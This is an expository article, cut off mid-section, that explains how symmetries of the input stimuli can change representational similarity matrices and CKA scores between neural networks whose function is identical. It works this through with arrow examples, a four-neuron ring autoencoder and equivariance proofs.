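# Gauge dependence of representational similarity matrices, and whether similarity comparisons between neural networks can be trusted

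## What is a representational similarity matrix, and what is a gauge variable?

A representational similarity matrix (RSM) is a table that records how similar a neural network's internal responses are for each pair of inputs in a chosen set. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers compute one table per network and compare the tables, which lets them compare networks with one another, and with brains, without first matching up individual neurons. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that the table can change while everything that matters to the network's function stays the same. They call the quantity that varies in such cases a gauge variable, a term borrowed from physics.

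Researchers compare networks because a network's error rate reveals little about how it solves its task. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), for example, examines whether two networks of the same design learn similar internal responses when trained from different random weights, and whether the layers of one design correspond to those of another. Other researchers ask whether artificial networks and brains come to encode the world in the same way.

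### From activations to a table

When a layer of a network receives an input $x$, each of its $n$ neurons produces a number, called its activation. The list of these numbers, written $h(x)$, is the layer's representation of $x$. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The more similar the activations for two inputs are, the closer together their points lie.

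To build an RSM, a researcher picks a finite set of inputs, the probe stimuli $s_1, \dots, s_m$, records the representation of each, and writes the representations side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$. The RSM is then

$$\mathrm{RSM} = H^\top H .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of $h(s_i)$ and $h(s_j)$, which is the sum of the products of each neuron's two activations. (Many machine-learning papers store the representations as rows instead, so they write the same table as $HH^\top$.) The table has $m$ rows and $m$ columns however many neurons the layer has, so layers of fifty and five thousand neurons yield tables of the same size.

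Take a layer with two neurons and three probe stimuli: an arrow pointing left, an arrow pointing right, and a vertical line. Suppose that the left arrow produces the activations (10, 0), the right arrow (3, 4) and the line (0, 5). Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&3&0\\0&4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^\top H=\begin{pmatrix}100&30&0\\30&25&20\\0&20&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one representation. The off-diagonal entries are dot products between different representations, which are 30 for the two arrows, 20 for the right arrow and the line, and 0 for the left arrow and the line.

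A dot product depends on both the angle between two representations and their lengths. The left arrow's vector is twice as long as the other two, which inflates its entries. The normalised RSM divides each dot product by both lengths, leaving the cosine of the angle. The cosine is 0.6 for the two arrows and 0.8 for the right arrow and the line. The right arrow is therefore most similar to the left arrow in the raw table, but to the line in the cosine table. The researcher's choice between the two tables affects the answer even before any networks are compared.

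### From two tables to one score

The practice of comparing such tables comes from neuroscience, where it addressed a practical problem. A researcher with a computational model and a set of brain recordings has no list that pairs the model's units with the recorded cells, or with the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing the tables of dissimilarities computed from the activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

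The procedure, usually shortened to RSA, starts by computing a table for each system from the same stimuli. Each entry is often one minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns. The researcher then lists the entries on one side of each table's diagonal (the other side repeats them) and correlates the two lists. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that analysts often use a rank correlation because they can't assume that the dissimilarities in a brain scan and those in a model are linearly related. RSA is therefore a family of measures whose properties depend on the choices made at each step.

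Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues adapted from earlier work on kernel methods. Write $K$ and $L$ for the RSMs of two networks on the same $m$ probe stimuli. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KCLC)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KCKC)\;\operatorname{tr}(LCLC)}},\qquad C=I-\tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying an RSM on both sides by the centering matrix $C$ gives the same result as subtracting the average representation from every representation before computing the RSM. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, describes CKA as the cosine between the two centered RSMs, with each read as one long vector. CKA equals 1 when one centered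 RSM is a positive multiple of the other.

Centering can greatly affect the measured similarities. If both neurons in the example had a constant background activity of 10 on top of their responses, the three cosines would go from 0.6, 0 and 0.8 to about 0.94, 0.87 and 0.99, and the layer would seem to barely distinguish the stimuli. The background shifts the average and each representation by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes it, and CKA doesn't change.

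Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of the formula is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. Comparing the tables of inputs therefore also compares all possible pairs of neurons, without requiring us to match individual neurons across the networks. A CKA of 0 means that, over the probe stimuli, no neuron in the first layer varies linearly with any neuron in the second.

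### Why rotations drop out

An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection of representation space. As a matrix $O$ it satisfies $O^\top O = I$, and that is all the algebra needed to see that it leaves dot products alone:

$$(O\,h(x))^\top (O\,h(y)) = h(x)^\top O^\top O\, h(y) = h(x)^\top h(y).$$

In the arrow example, the reflection

$$O=\tfrac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

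carries the three representations to (6, 8), (5, 0) and (4, −3). Neuron by neuron, this looks like a different layer. The second neuron used to be silent for the left arrow and now has its largest activation there. Yet the dot products are still 30, 20 and 0, the squared lengths are still 100, 25 and 25, and the RSM is the same in every entry.

Conversely, two sets of vectors with the same table of dot products differ only by an orthogonal transformation, a classical fact that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out. The raw RSM therefore discards the orientation of the cloud of points and keeps the rest of its geometry.

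For a long time, discarding the orientation of the cloud seemed right. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and renumbering them is an orthogonal transformation, so two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons get identical RSMs. Rotating one layer's activations also need not change the network's output, since the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Kornblith and colleagues add that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals. An arbitrary linear transformation would alter those paths. On this view, the cloud's orientation is an accident of the random initialization, and a fair comparison should ignore it.

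A measure's invariance class is the set of transformations that leave its score unchanged. For standard CKA, the class contains orthogonal transformations, multiplication of all activations by one positive number, and the addition of a constant vector. RSA's class depends on which version is used. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists the original version, which uses Pearson correlation as its inner measure, as not generally invariant to orthogonal transformations. Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's average across neurons, and a rotation can change this average.

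Klabunde and colleagues also say that a measure's invariance class should contain exactly the transformations under which the researcher regards two representations as equivalent. The measure will treat equivalent networks as different if the class is too narrow, and miss real differences if it is too wide. Researchers disagree about which transformations belong in the class, and the answer for a given question depends on which differences between two representations do not affect what the network does.

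### What physicists mean by a gauge

Physics has an old version of this problem. The force on an electric charge depends on how the electric potential varies from place to place, so adding the same amount to the potential everywhere changes no force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) describes an experiment of Faraday's that Maxwell used to illustrate this. Charging a hollow metal vessel raises the potential of every object inside along with that of the vessel, but has no physical effect on the objects. Magnetism allows more freedom than adding a constant. *Historical roots of gauge invariance* (Jackson and Okun, 2001) traces how nineteenth-century physicists wrote competing formulas for the vector potential, the quantity from which they derived magnetic forces, and how Helmholtz ended the argument in 1870 by showing that two of the rival formulas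 were physically equivalent. To calculate anything, a physicist still has to choose one version, which is called fixing the gauge, but a correct final result doesn't depend on the choice.

The word "gauge" comes from Hermann Weyl's 1918 attempt to unify gravity with electromagnetism. Weyl let the standard of length vary from point to point, and a gauge was the measuring scale chosen by convention at each point. Physicists rejected the theory on empirical grounds, but Weyl later carried the name over to the quantum theory of charged matter, where it no longer had anything to do with length. According to Jackson and Okun, he first used "gauge invariance" in English in 1929.

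Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use the word for a quantity that a researcher must fix in order to specify a representation completely, but that makes no difference to the function of interest. In their simplest example, a ring of four neurons, it is the angle at which the whole set of receptive fields sits on the ring. (A neuron's receptive field is the range of inputs to which it responds.)

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth attach an important caveat to the borrowing. In electromagnetism, no measurement reveals the value of the vector potential at a point. The gauge in a neural network, however, can be observed by recording the neurons and seeing where their receptive fields lie, even though it is irrelevant to function. An RSM that changes with the gauge therefore reflects an actual difference between two codes, and whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Someone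 who studies how individual neurons divide up the stimuli may want to see the difference, but someone who takes a low similarity score as a sign that two networks compute different things will draw the wrong conclusion. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the dependence a confound in the statistical sense, a factor that can systematically shift the outcome of an analysis, and say it may be "either a bug or a feature".

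### Two sources of gauge freedom

Gauge freedom in a network comparison has two sources. One is a change of basis inside the network. If a layer's activations $h$ pass to the next layer through a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $h$ by $Ah$ and $W$ by $WA^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the next layer's input unchanged, because $WA^{-1}Ah = Wh$. The network therefore gives the same output for every input. The RSM also stays the same when $A$ is orthogonal, but most invertible matrices are not orthogonal and can change it. In the arrow example, doubling the first neuron's activations and halving the weights leading out of it raises the cosine between the two arrows from 0.6 to 0.83 and lowers the cosine between the right arrow and the line from 0.8 to 0.55. The right arrow's nearest neighbour changes from the line to the other arrow.

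The other source is a symmetry of the stimuli, meaning a transformation of the inputs that leaves their distribution unchanged. Suppose left and right arrows are equally common in the data. Mirroring the inputs swaps the two arrows and maps the line onto itself, so the distribution stays the same. The corresponding gauge transformation swaps the arrows' representations, so the left arrow now gets (3, 4) and the right arrow gets (10, 0), while the line keeps (0, 5). In general, for a symmetry $g$, the new representation of $x$ is $h(g^{-1}x)$. The layer produces the same activation vectors with the same frequencies as before, but for different inputs.

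Swapping the vectors for left and right arrows preserves slightly less than a change of basis does, because it keeps the accuracy the same but can change individual answers. Suppose the rest of the network has to tell arrows from lines and makes mistakes on some left arrows. After the swap, it makes the same mistakes on right arrows, and its accuracy is unchanged because the two arrows are equally common. If the task is to report which way the arrow points, the accuracy stays the same only if the readout also exchanges its two answers. If a task penalized mistakes on left arrows more than mistakes on right arrows, the swap would matter, and the assignment of vectors to arrows would no longer count as a gauge.

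The RSM is not indifferent to the swap. The two arrows' vectors have different lengths, so no rotation or reflection can exchange them, and the table of dot products becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}25&30&20\\30&100&0\\20&0&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

It contains the same nine numbers as the original table, in a different arrangement. The CKA between the two tables is 0.004, about as close to complete dissimilarity as the score can get, for two codes that serve every mirror-respecting task equally well. (Three probe stimuli make such an extreme value easy to produce.)

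Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the first kind of symmetry intrinsic, since it belongs to the network's architecture, and the second extrinsic, since it belongs to the data. Designers of similarity measures have mostly worked on the intrinsic kind. The RSM's invariance to rotations is one result of that work, but it does not generally make the RSM invariant to extrinsic symmetries.

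## What happens to the matrix when the gauge is changed?

The arrow example had only one gauge transformation, swapping left and right. If the inputs lie on a circle, every rotation is a symmetry, and the gauge variable is a continuous angle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth study this case in a network with four hidden neurons, small enough to work through by hand.

### Four neurons on a ring

Each input is a direction, such as the direction of the wind, written as a point on the unit circle, $x=(\cos\psi,\sin\psi)$. All directions are equally common. The network is an autoencoder, which means that it has to reproduce its input at the output after passing it through a hidden layer. Hidden neuron $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$ of length 1, which points at the angle $\theta_i$, and its activation is

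$$h_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x)=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\psi-\theta_i)\bigr),\qquad \theta_i=\varphi+(i-1)\cdot 90^\circ .$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to inputs in its preferred direction $\theta_i$, less as the input turns away, and not at all once it is 90 degrees or more away. Its receptive field is a half circle. The neuron's tuning curve plots its activation against the input's direction, and its tuning width is the angle over which it responds, here 180 degrees.

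The four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the gauge variable $\varphi$ is their common offset. A layer with offset $\varphi$ responds to the direction $\psi$ exactly as a layer with offset 0 responds to $\psi-\varphi$. Changing $\varphi$ therefore assigns each activation vector to a rotated input, as the definition of a gauge transformation requires.

Three neurons with evenly spaced half-circle receptive fields would not be enough, because some directions would activate only one neuron, and that neuron responds identically to inputs 20 degrees to the left and right of its preferred direction. Four neurons remove the ambiguity, and crickets have a very similar circuit. In *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons*, Keemink and van Rossum (2025) model the cricket's wind sense as four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart and the same rectified-cosine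 tuning, but slightly wider.

For the probe stimuli, take the four compass points $s_1=(1,0)$, $s_2=(0,1)$, $s_3=(-1,0)$ and $s_4=(0,-1)$. For $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, their representations are

$$\begin{aligned}
h(s_1)&=(\cos\varphi,\,0,\,0,\,\sin\varphi), & h(s_2)&=(\sin\varphi,\,\cos\varphi,\,0,\,0),\\
h(s_3)&=(0,\,\sin\varphi,\,\cos\varphi,\,0), & h(s_4)&=(0,\,0,\,\sin\varphi,\,\cos\varphi).
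\end{aligned}$$

Each probe activates the two neurons on either side of it. Taking the dot product of every pair of these vectors gives

$$\mathrm{RSM}=I+\rho\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi .$$

The diagonal is 1 because $\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$, so the raw and cosine tables are the same. Opposite probes share no active neuron, so their dot product is 0. Probes at right angles share one active neuron, and their entry $\rho$ depends on the gauge. It rises from 0 at $\varphi=0$ to about 0.35 at $\varphi=\pi/8$ (22.5 degrees) and 0.5 at $\varphi=\pi/4$ (45 degrees), then falls back to 0 at $\varphi=\pi/2$ (90 degrees). The cycle then repeats, because a quarter turn moves each neuron into its neighbour's place, which only renumbers them.

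The reason is the shape of the closed curve that the representation traces in the four-dimensional activation space as the input goes once around the circle. The curve consists of four quarter-circle arcs, each in the plane of two neighbouring neurons' axes. It has a sharp corner wherever the input passes a preferred direction, because one neuron stops responding there and another starts. Changing $\varphi$ moves the four probes along the curve without changing the curve itself. At $\varphi=0$ the probes are at the corners, and the straight-line distance from each to the next is about 1.41. At $\varphi=\pi/4$ they are in the middle of the arcs, and the distance is 1. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation of activation space can map one set of four points onto the other.

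An entry does not change with the gauge as long as its two inputs lie between the same two preferred directions. Both inputs then activate the same pair of neurons, and their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.71 for inputs 45 degrees apart. If a preferred direction falls between those inputs, they share only one active neuron and the entry rises, to at most 0.85. The gauge can therefore change this entry by up to about 0.15, compared with 0.5 for inputs at right angles, so the size of the effect depends on which probe stimuli the researcher picks.

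### The readout that turns with the neurons

The output layer recovers the input exactly at every $\varphi$. It does so by giving each neuron an outgoing weight vector equal to its incoming one, so that the output is $y=\sum_i h_i w_i$. Neurons 1 and 3 prefer opposite directions, which means that $w_3=-w_1$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$ for any number $z$, the two of them together contribute $(w_1^\top x)\,w_1$. Neurons 2 and 4 contribute $(w_2^\top x)\,w_2$ in the same way, and so

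$$y=(w_1^\top x)\,w_1+(w_2^\top x)\,w_2=x .$$

The last step holds because $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so they form a pair of axes. A vector is the sum of its components along two such axes, whichever way they point.

We can check this with $\varphi=\pi/8$ and the input $(1,0)$. Neuron 1 has activation 0.924 and weight vector (0.924, 0.383), and neuron 4 has activation 0.383 and weight vector (0.383, −0.924). The first coordinate of the output is $0.924^2+0.383^2=1$, and the second is $0.924\cdot0.383-0.383\cdot0.924=0$.

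The outgoing weights have to rotate with the neurons. Each network returns every direction correctly with its own output layer, but if we attached the output layer of the $\varphi=0$ network to the hidden layer of the $\varphi=\pi/4$ network, every direction it returned would be off by 45 degrees.

Noise weakens the equivalence for single inputs. Keemink and van Rossum added random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the peak response to their cricket model, and three common methods of estimating the wind direction all gave systematically wrong estimates, even after averaging over many trials. The error was zero at the preferred directions and halfway between them, and elsewhere it mostly shifted the estimate away from the nearest preferred direction. A noisy network with a different $\varphi$ would therefore make its errors at different wind directions, though its average error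 would be the same, as in the arrow example.

### What CKA reports

Write $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the neighbour entries of two such networks with offsets $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. On the four probes, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth obtain

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{3-2(\rho_1+\rho_2)+4\rho_1\rho_2}{\sqrt{(3-4\rho_1+4\rho_1^2)(3-4\rho_2+4\rho_2^2)}} .$$

Two networks with the same offset score 1. Offsets of 0 and $\pi/8$ give 0.92, and offsets of $\pi/8$ and $\pi/4$ give 0.98. The lowest score is between $\varphi=0$ and $\varphi=\pi/4$, where $\rho_1=0$ and $\rho_2=1/2$. The numerator is then 2 and the denominator $\sqrt{3\cdot 2}$, so the score is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. The minimum is the same without centering. Both networks reproduce every input exactly, and they have the same number of neurons with the same tuning curves, up to a common shift.

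A result about linear readouts explains the missing 0.18. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a readout that predicts a target number for each probe from a weighted sum of the activations, with a penalty on large weights. They prove that linear CKA is the agreement between the two networks' best readouts, averaged over many random targets and normalised.

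With four probes and the mean removed, every target is a mixture of three basic ones. The first separates $s_1$ from $s_3$, the second separates $s_2$ from $s_4$, and the third separates the horizontal pair ($s_1$ and $s_3$) from the vertical pair ($s_2$ and $s_4$). Both networks support the first two equally well. At $\varphi=0$, where each probe has a neuron that responds only to it, the third is just as easy. At $\varphi=\pi/4$ the third is impossible, because the representations of the horizontal pair add up to the same vector as those of the vertical pair, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. The networks therefore match on two of the three targets, and the score is $2/(\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt2)$.

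So the low score reflects a real difference in what a linear readout can extract from these four inputs. The difference favours neither network, because the roles reverse on the four diagonal directions, where only the $\varphi=\pi/4$ network can separate one diagonal axis from the other. The offset would stop being a gauge variable if, for example, a later stage had to tell horizontal winds from vertical ones with a single weighted sum.

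The figure of 0.82 also depends partly on the choice of four probes. The lowest CKA rises to 0.89 with eight evenly spaced probes, and to 0.94 with probes spread densely around the whole circle. A dense set includes many pairs of inputs that lie between the same two preferred directions, and the matrix entries for those pairs agree between the two networks.

### What an analyst would read into the two tables

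Here are the tables at the two extremes, $\varphi=0$ on the left and $\varphi=\pi/4$ on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Someone who saw only these tables would probably conclude that the networks encode direction in different ways. In the left table all four directions are equally dissimilar, so $s_1$ is no closer to its neighbour $s_2$ than to its opposite $s_3$, and the layer seems to sort its inputs into four separate categories. In the right table only neighbours overlap, which shows the circular arrangement of the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe the two extremes as an axis-aligned code and a fully mixed one.

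In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain the rule of thumb behind this reading. Narrow tuning curves produce a "splitter" code, in which inputs 30 degrees apart may be represented as far apart as inputs 90 degrees apart. Wide tuning curves produce a "lumper" code, in which nearby inputs have overlapping representations. Every neuron in both networks here responds over the same 180 degrees, yet the rule would lead us to infer narrower tuning from the left table than from the right one. The rule is reliable when preferred directions cover the circle so densely that the position of any one neuron hardly matters, and four neurons are too few for that.

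Neuroscientists use similarity patterns to decide between kinds of code. In *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*, Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues (2025) had volunteers estimate the changing probability of an event in a scanner. They then compared the activity patterns for different probabilities to test whether responses rise or fall steadily with probability or favour particular ranges of it. The gauge problem does not undermine their finding that the code is non-monotonic, because probability has no rotational symmetry and they also estimated the tuning curve of each small volume of tissue directly. Orientation and heading do have rotational symmetry, so an analysis of either that relied on the matrix alone would be vulnerable to the problem.

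### Adding neurons

With more neurons the effect shrinks quickly, provided that the receptive fields stay as wide as before. Space $n$ neurons evenly around the circle, each with a half-circle receptive field. For any even $n$, the same readout recovers the input exactly at every $\varphi$, once we multiply its weights by $4/n$. When $n$ is a multiple of four, the table for the four compass points also keeps its form, with $n/4$ on the diagonal, 0 for opposite probes and a single shared value for probes at right angles. Dividing that value by the diagonal gives a cosine, and the distance between its highest and lowest values as $\varphi$ varies is

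$$\Delta_n=\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sin(2\pi/n)}-\frac{1}{\tan(2\pi/n)}\right)=\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n} .$$

The last column of the table below gives the CKA between the two most different offsets, computed on the same four probes.

| Neurons | Lowest cosine | Highest cosine | Range | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.999 |

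For large $n$ the range is close to $2\pi/n^2$, so doubling the number of neurons cuts it to about a quarter, and the cosine approaches $1/\pi$, about 0.32, whatever the offset. Each corner of the curve now involves only one of many active neurons, so the corners are slight and the curve looks almost the same from every point on it. Even with only eight broadly tuned neurons, changing the gauge barely affects CKA on these probes.

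However, the circle is the easiest case. Halving the spacing between receptive fields takes twice as many neurons on a circle, four times as many on the surface of a sphere, and in general $2^d$ times as many for inputs that vary in $d$ independent ways. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore expect the number of neurons needed to suppress the effect to grow exponentially with $d$.

### Why narrow receptive fields bring the effect back

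The range of the cosine depends on how many neurons respond to a given input, which depends on the tuning width as well as on $n$. Suppose that sixteen neurons have receptive fields 45 degrees wide instead of 180. Their preferred directions are 22.5 degrees apart, so each input activates at most two of them, as in the four-neuron ring. Take two probes 22.5 degrees apart. If both sit on preferred directions, each activates a different neuron and the cosine is 0. If both sit midway between preferred directions, each activates two neurons equally, they have one neuron in common, and the cosine is 0.5. The range is again 0.5, twenty times its value for sixteen broadly tuned neurons.

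The argument holds for any number of neurons if the receptive fields narrow in step with the spacing. A ring of 1,600 neurons with receptive fields just under half a degree wide has the same range of 0.5. In Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, the range depends almost entirely on the product of neuron number and tuning width. Narrowing the receptive fields has nearly the same effect as stretching the circle of inputs under a fixed set of neurons.

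In a narrowly tuned population, though, the gauge affects the cosine only between probes that lie close together. Probes more than one tuning width apart never share an active neuron, so their cosine is 0 at every offset. A researcher who sampled the 1,600-neuron ring at four equally spaced points would get the identity matrix at every offset and see no gauge dependence.

In Keemink and van Rossum's noisy populations, the systematic error in the estimated direction dropped rapidly when they added neurons and narrowed the tuning to keep the average number of active neurons the same. Under the same scaling, the matrix entry for neighbouring probes keeps its full range. As such a population grows, the offset therefore matters less to the accuracy of the estimates, but it can still change the matrix as much as it does with four neurons.

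Some codes in large models also have only a few units active at a time. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text with ten features. The receptive fields of these features tile the character count, and about two features are active for most counts. A line of text has a beginning and an end, so this count lacks the rotational symmetry of the ring, but the overlap between receptive fields is about as sparse as in the ring.

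### Unequal amplitudes

Every neuron so far has had the same peak response, which is unlikely in a trained network. If each neuron's activation is instead multiplied by its own amplitude $a_i$, the entry for $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the four-neuron ring becomes $a_i^2\,|\sin\varphi\cos\varphi|$, where $i$ is the neuron whose preferred direction lies between the two probes. The entry peaks at about 0.61 if that neuron has an amplitude of 1.1, and at about 0.41 if a quarter turn replaces it with a neuron of amplitude 0.9. Because a quarter turn no longer just renumbers identical neurons, the table generally repeats only after a full turn. The diagonal entries now vary with $\varphi$ too.

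Uneven amplitudes add a second source of variation without removing the first. The entry still drops to 0 whenever the preferred directions line up with the probes, whatever the amplitudes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth simulated a hundred sets of receptive fields, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the amplitudes. The rise and fall with $\varphi$ was still noticeable, and was clearest in the average over all the sets.

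The amplitudes need not affect the output either, because dividing each neuron's outgoing weights by $a_i$ in the output layer cancels them. This is the same kind of change of basis as doubling one neuron's activations in the arrow example. Two rings with different offsets and amplitudes can therefore compute exactly the same function but have different tables. Both kinds of gauge freedom contribute to that difference, and a single CKA score does not separate their contributions.

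## When does a change of gauge leave the matrix unchanged?

Changing the offset of the four-neuron ring from 0 to 90 degrees leaves its RSM unchanged, but changing it from 0 to 45 degrees does not. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that, for any encoder and any symmetry, a gauge transformation leaves the RSM unchanged only if it applies the same orthogonal matrix to every representation. Performance stays the same under much weaker conditions, so two networks can be equally good at a task and still have different matrices.

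### Groups, and tasks that respect them

The symmetries of a set of inputs form a group, which is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, including one that does nothing. Rotations of the circle form a group, for example: turning by 30 degrees and then by 40 is the same as turning by 70, and turning back undoes it. The mirror flip that swaps left and right arrows gives a group with only two elements, the flip and doing nothing.

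Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of the inputs. A group $G$ is a stimulus symmetry only if $\mu(gA)=\mu(A)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every set of inputs $A$. This can hold for images as well as for points on a circle. For example, rotation is a symmetry of a dataset that contains an image at every angle equally often, even though no single pixel records the angle.

As before, the gauge transformation replaces an encoder $h$ by $(g\cdot h)(x)=h(g^{-1}x)$, so that $gx$ gets the vector that $x$ had.

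A task assigns a correct answer $t(x)$ to every input $x$. It is invariant if applying a symmetry $g$ to the input never changes the answer, $t(gx)=t(x)$. For example, judging the wind's strength is invariant under rotation. A task is equivariant if the answer transforms along with the input, $t(gx)=g\,t(x)$. Reporting the wind's direction is equivariant under rotation, because if the wind turns by 30 degrees, the correct answer does too. Autoencoding is also equivariant, because the correct answer is the input itself, $t(x)=x$.

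### Why performance stays the same

Let $f$ be a readout, which turns a representation into an answer, and let $\ell$ be a loss, which measures how far that answer is from the correct one. The loss must also be invariant, meaning that it doesn't change when both answers are transformed by $g$. One such loss is the angle between the true and reported wind directions.

Now transform the encoder by $g$, and have the readout apply $g$ to each of its old answers. The average loss becomes

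$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\bigl(t(x),\,g f(h(g^{-1}x))\bigr)
&=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell\bigl(t(gx'),\,g f(h(x'))\bigr)\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell\bigl(g\,t(x'),\,g f(h(x'))\bigr)\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell\bigl(t(x'),\,f(h(x'))\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes $x=gx'$. The symmetry preserves the distribution of $x$, so $x'$ has the same distribution. The second line uses the equivariance of the task, and the third uses the invariance of the loss. The result is the average loss of the original network.

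Every readout of the old encoder therefore has a matching readout of the new one with the same loss, so the best achievable loss is the same. This holds even for restricted readouts. If $g$ rotates the answers, the match for a linear readout is also linear, and its weights have the same norm.

For invariant tasks, the readout needs no adjustment. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the gauge transformation then leaves the joint distribution of representations and correct answers unchanged, so any fixed classifier keeps its accuracy. This holds even if the loss is not invariant.

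Fixing the readout matters when the task is equivariant. Suppose that $f$ was perfect for the old encoder. Attached to the new one, it returns $f(h(g^{-1}x))=t(g^{-1}x)$, which equals $g^{-1}t(x)$ by equivariance. Every answer is off by the same transformation, just as the mismatched ring's wind directions were all off by 45 degrees. The gauge therefore matters for any downstream stage that can't relearn its weights.

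### The condition on the matrix

After a gauge transformation, the RSM entry for $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product of $h(g^{-1}x)$ and $h(g^{-1}x')$. For the RSM to stay the same under every rotation of a circle, each entry must depend only on the angle between the two inputs.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that this is equivalent to a condition on the representations themselves. The entries for all pairs of inputs are unchanged under $g$ if and only if there is an orthogonal matrix $O(g)$ with

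$$(g\cdot h)(x)=O(g)\,h(x)\quad\text{for every input }x .$$

The matrix can depend on $g$ but not on $x$. If it could depend on $x$, the condition would rule out almost nothing, because any vector can be rotated onto any other vector of the same length.

An orthogonal change of gauge leaves the matrix unchanged, because orthogonal matrices preserve dot products. Conversely, suppose the transformed encoder $\tilde h$ gives the same dot products as $h$ for every pair of inputs. Pick inputs $x_1,\dots,x_p$ whose representations under $h$ form a basis for the span of all its representations. The vectors $\tilde h(x_i)$ have the same dot products with one another as the vectors $h(x_i)$, so some orthogonal matrix $O$ maps each $h(x_i)$ to $\tilde h(x_i)$.

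It remains to show that $O$ also works for any other input $x$. Its representation is a weighted sum of the basis vectors, $h(x)=\sum_i a_i h(x_i)$, and so

$$\tilde h(x)^\top O\,h(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\tilde h(x)^\top\tilde h(x_i)=\sum_i a_i\,h(x)^\top h(x_i)=\|h(x)\|^2 .$$

The middle step uses the fact that the dot products of $x$ with each $x_i$ are unchanged. The lengths are unchanged too, and therefore

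$$\|\tilde h(x)-O\,h(x)\|^2=\|h(x)\|^2-2\|h(x)\|^2+\|h(x)\|^2=0 .$$

So $O$ carries $h(x)$ exactly to $\tilde h(x)$.

Gupta, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, proved essentially the same result for a different purpose, which was to make alterations to an image, such as cropping it or shifting its colours, act as rotations of its representation. Their training penalty is the average squared change in an RSM entry when both images undergo the same alteration. They show that if the penalty is zero, each alteration acts on every representation as the same orthogonal matrix, and the matrix for two alterations in a row is the product of their matrices.

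In practice the penalty doesn't reach zero. Gupta and colleagues looked for the single rotation that best mapped the representations of a batch of images to those of the altered images. The fit was better than for a network trained without the penalty, but still approximate.

The condition for CKA is slightly looser. Over the whole input distribution, the CKA between an encoder and its transformed version is 1 if a single orthogonal matrix relates their representations after we subtract the average. A gauge transformation produces the same vectors with the same frequencies, so it can't change their average or overall spread.

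### Networks that meet the condition by construction

In an equivariant architecture, the designer ties the weights together so that transforming the input transforms each hidden layer by a known matrix. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes one such network. Its first layer has 16 learned filters, each in eight rotated copies, which gives 128 feature maps. Each map records where in the image one copy responds. Rotating the image by 45 degrees rotates every map by 45 degrees and moves it to the next copy in that filter's cycle of eight.

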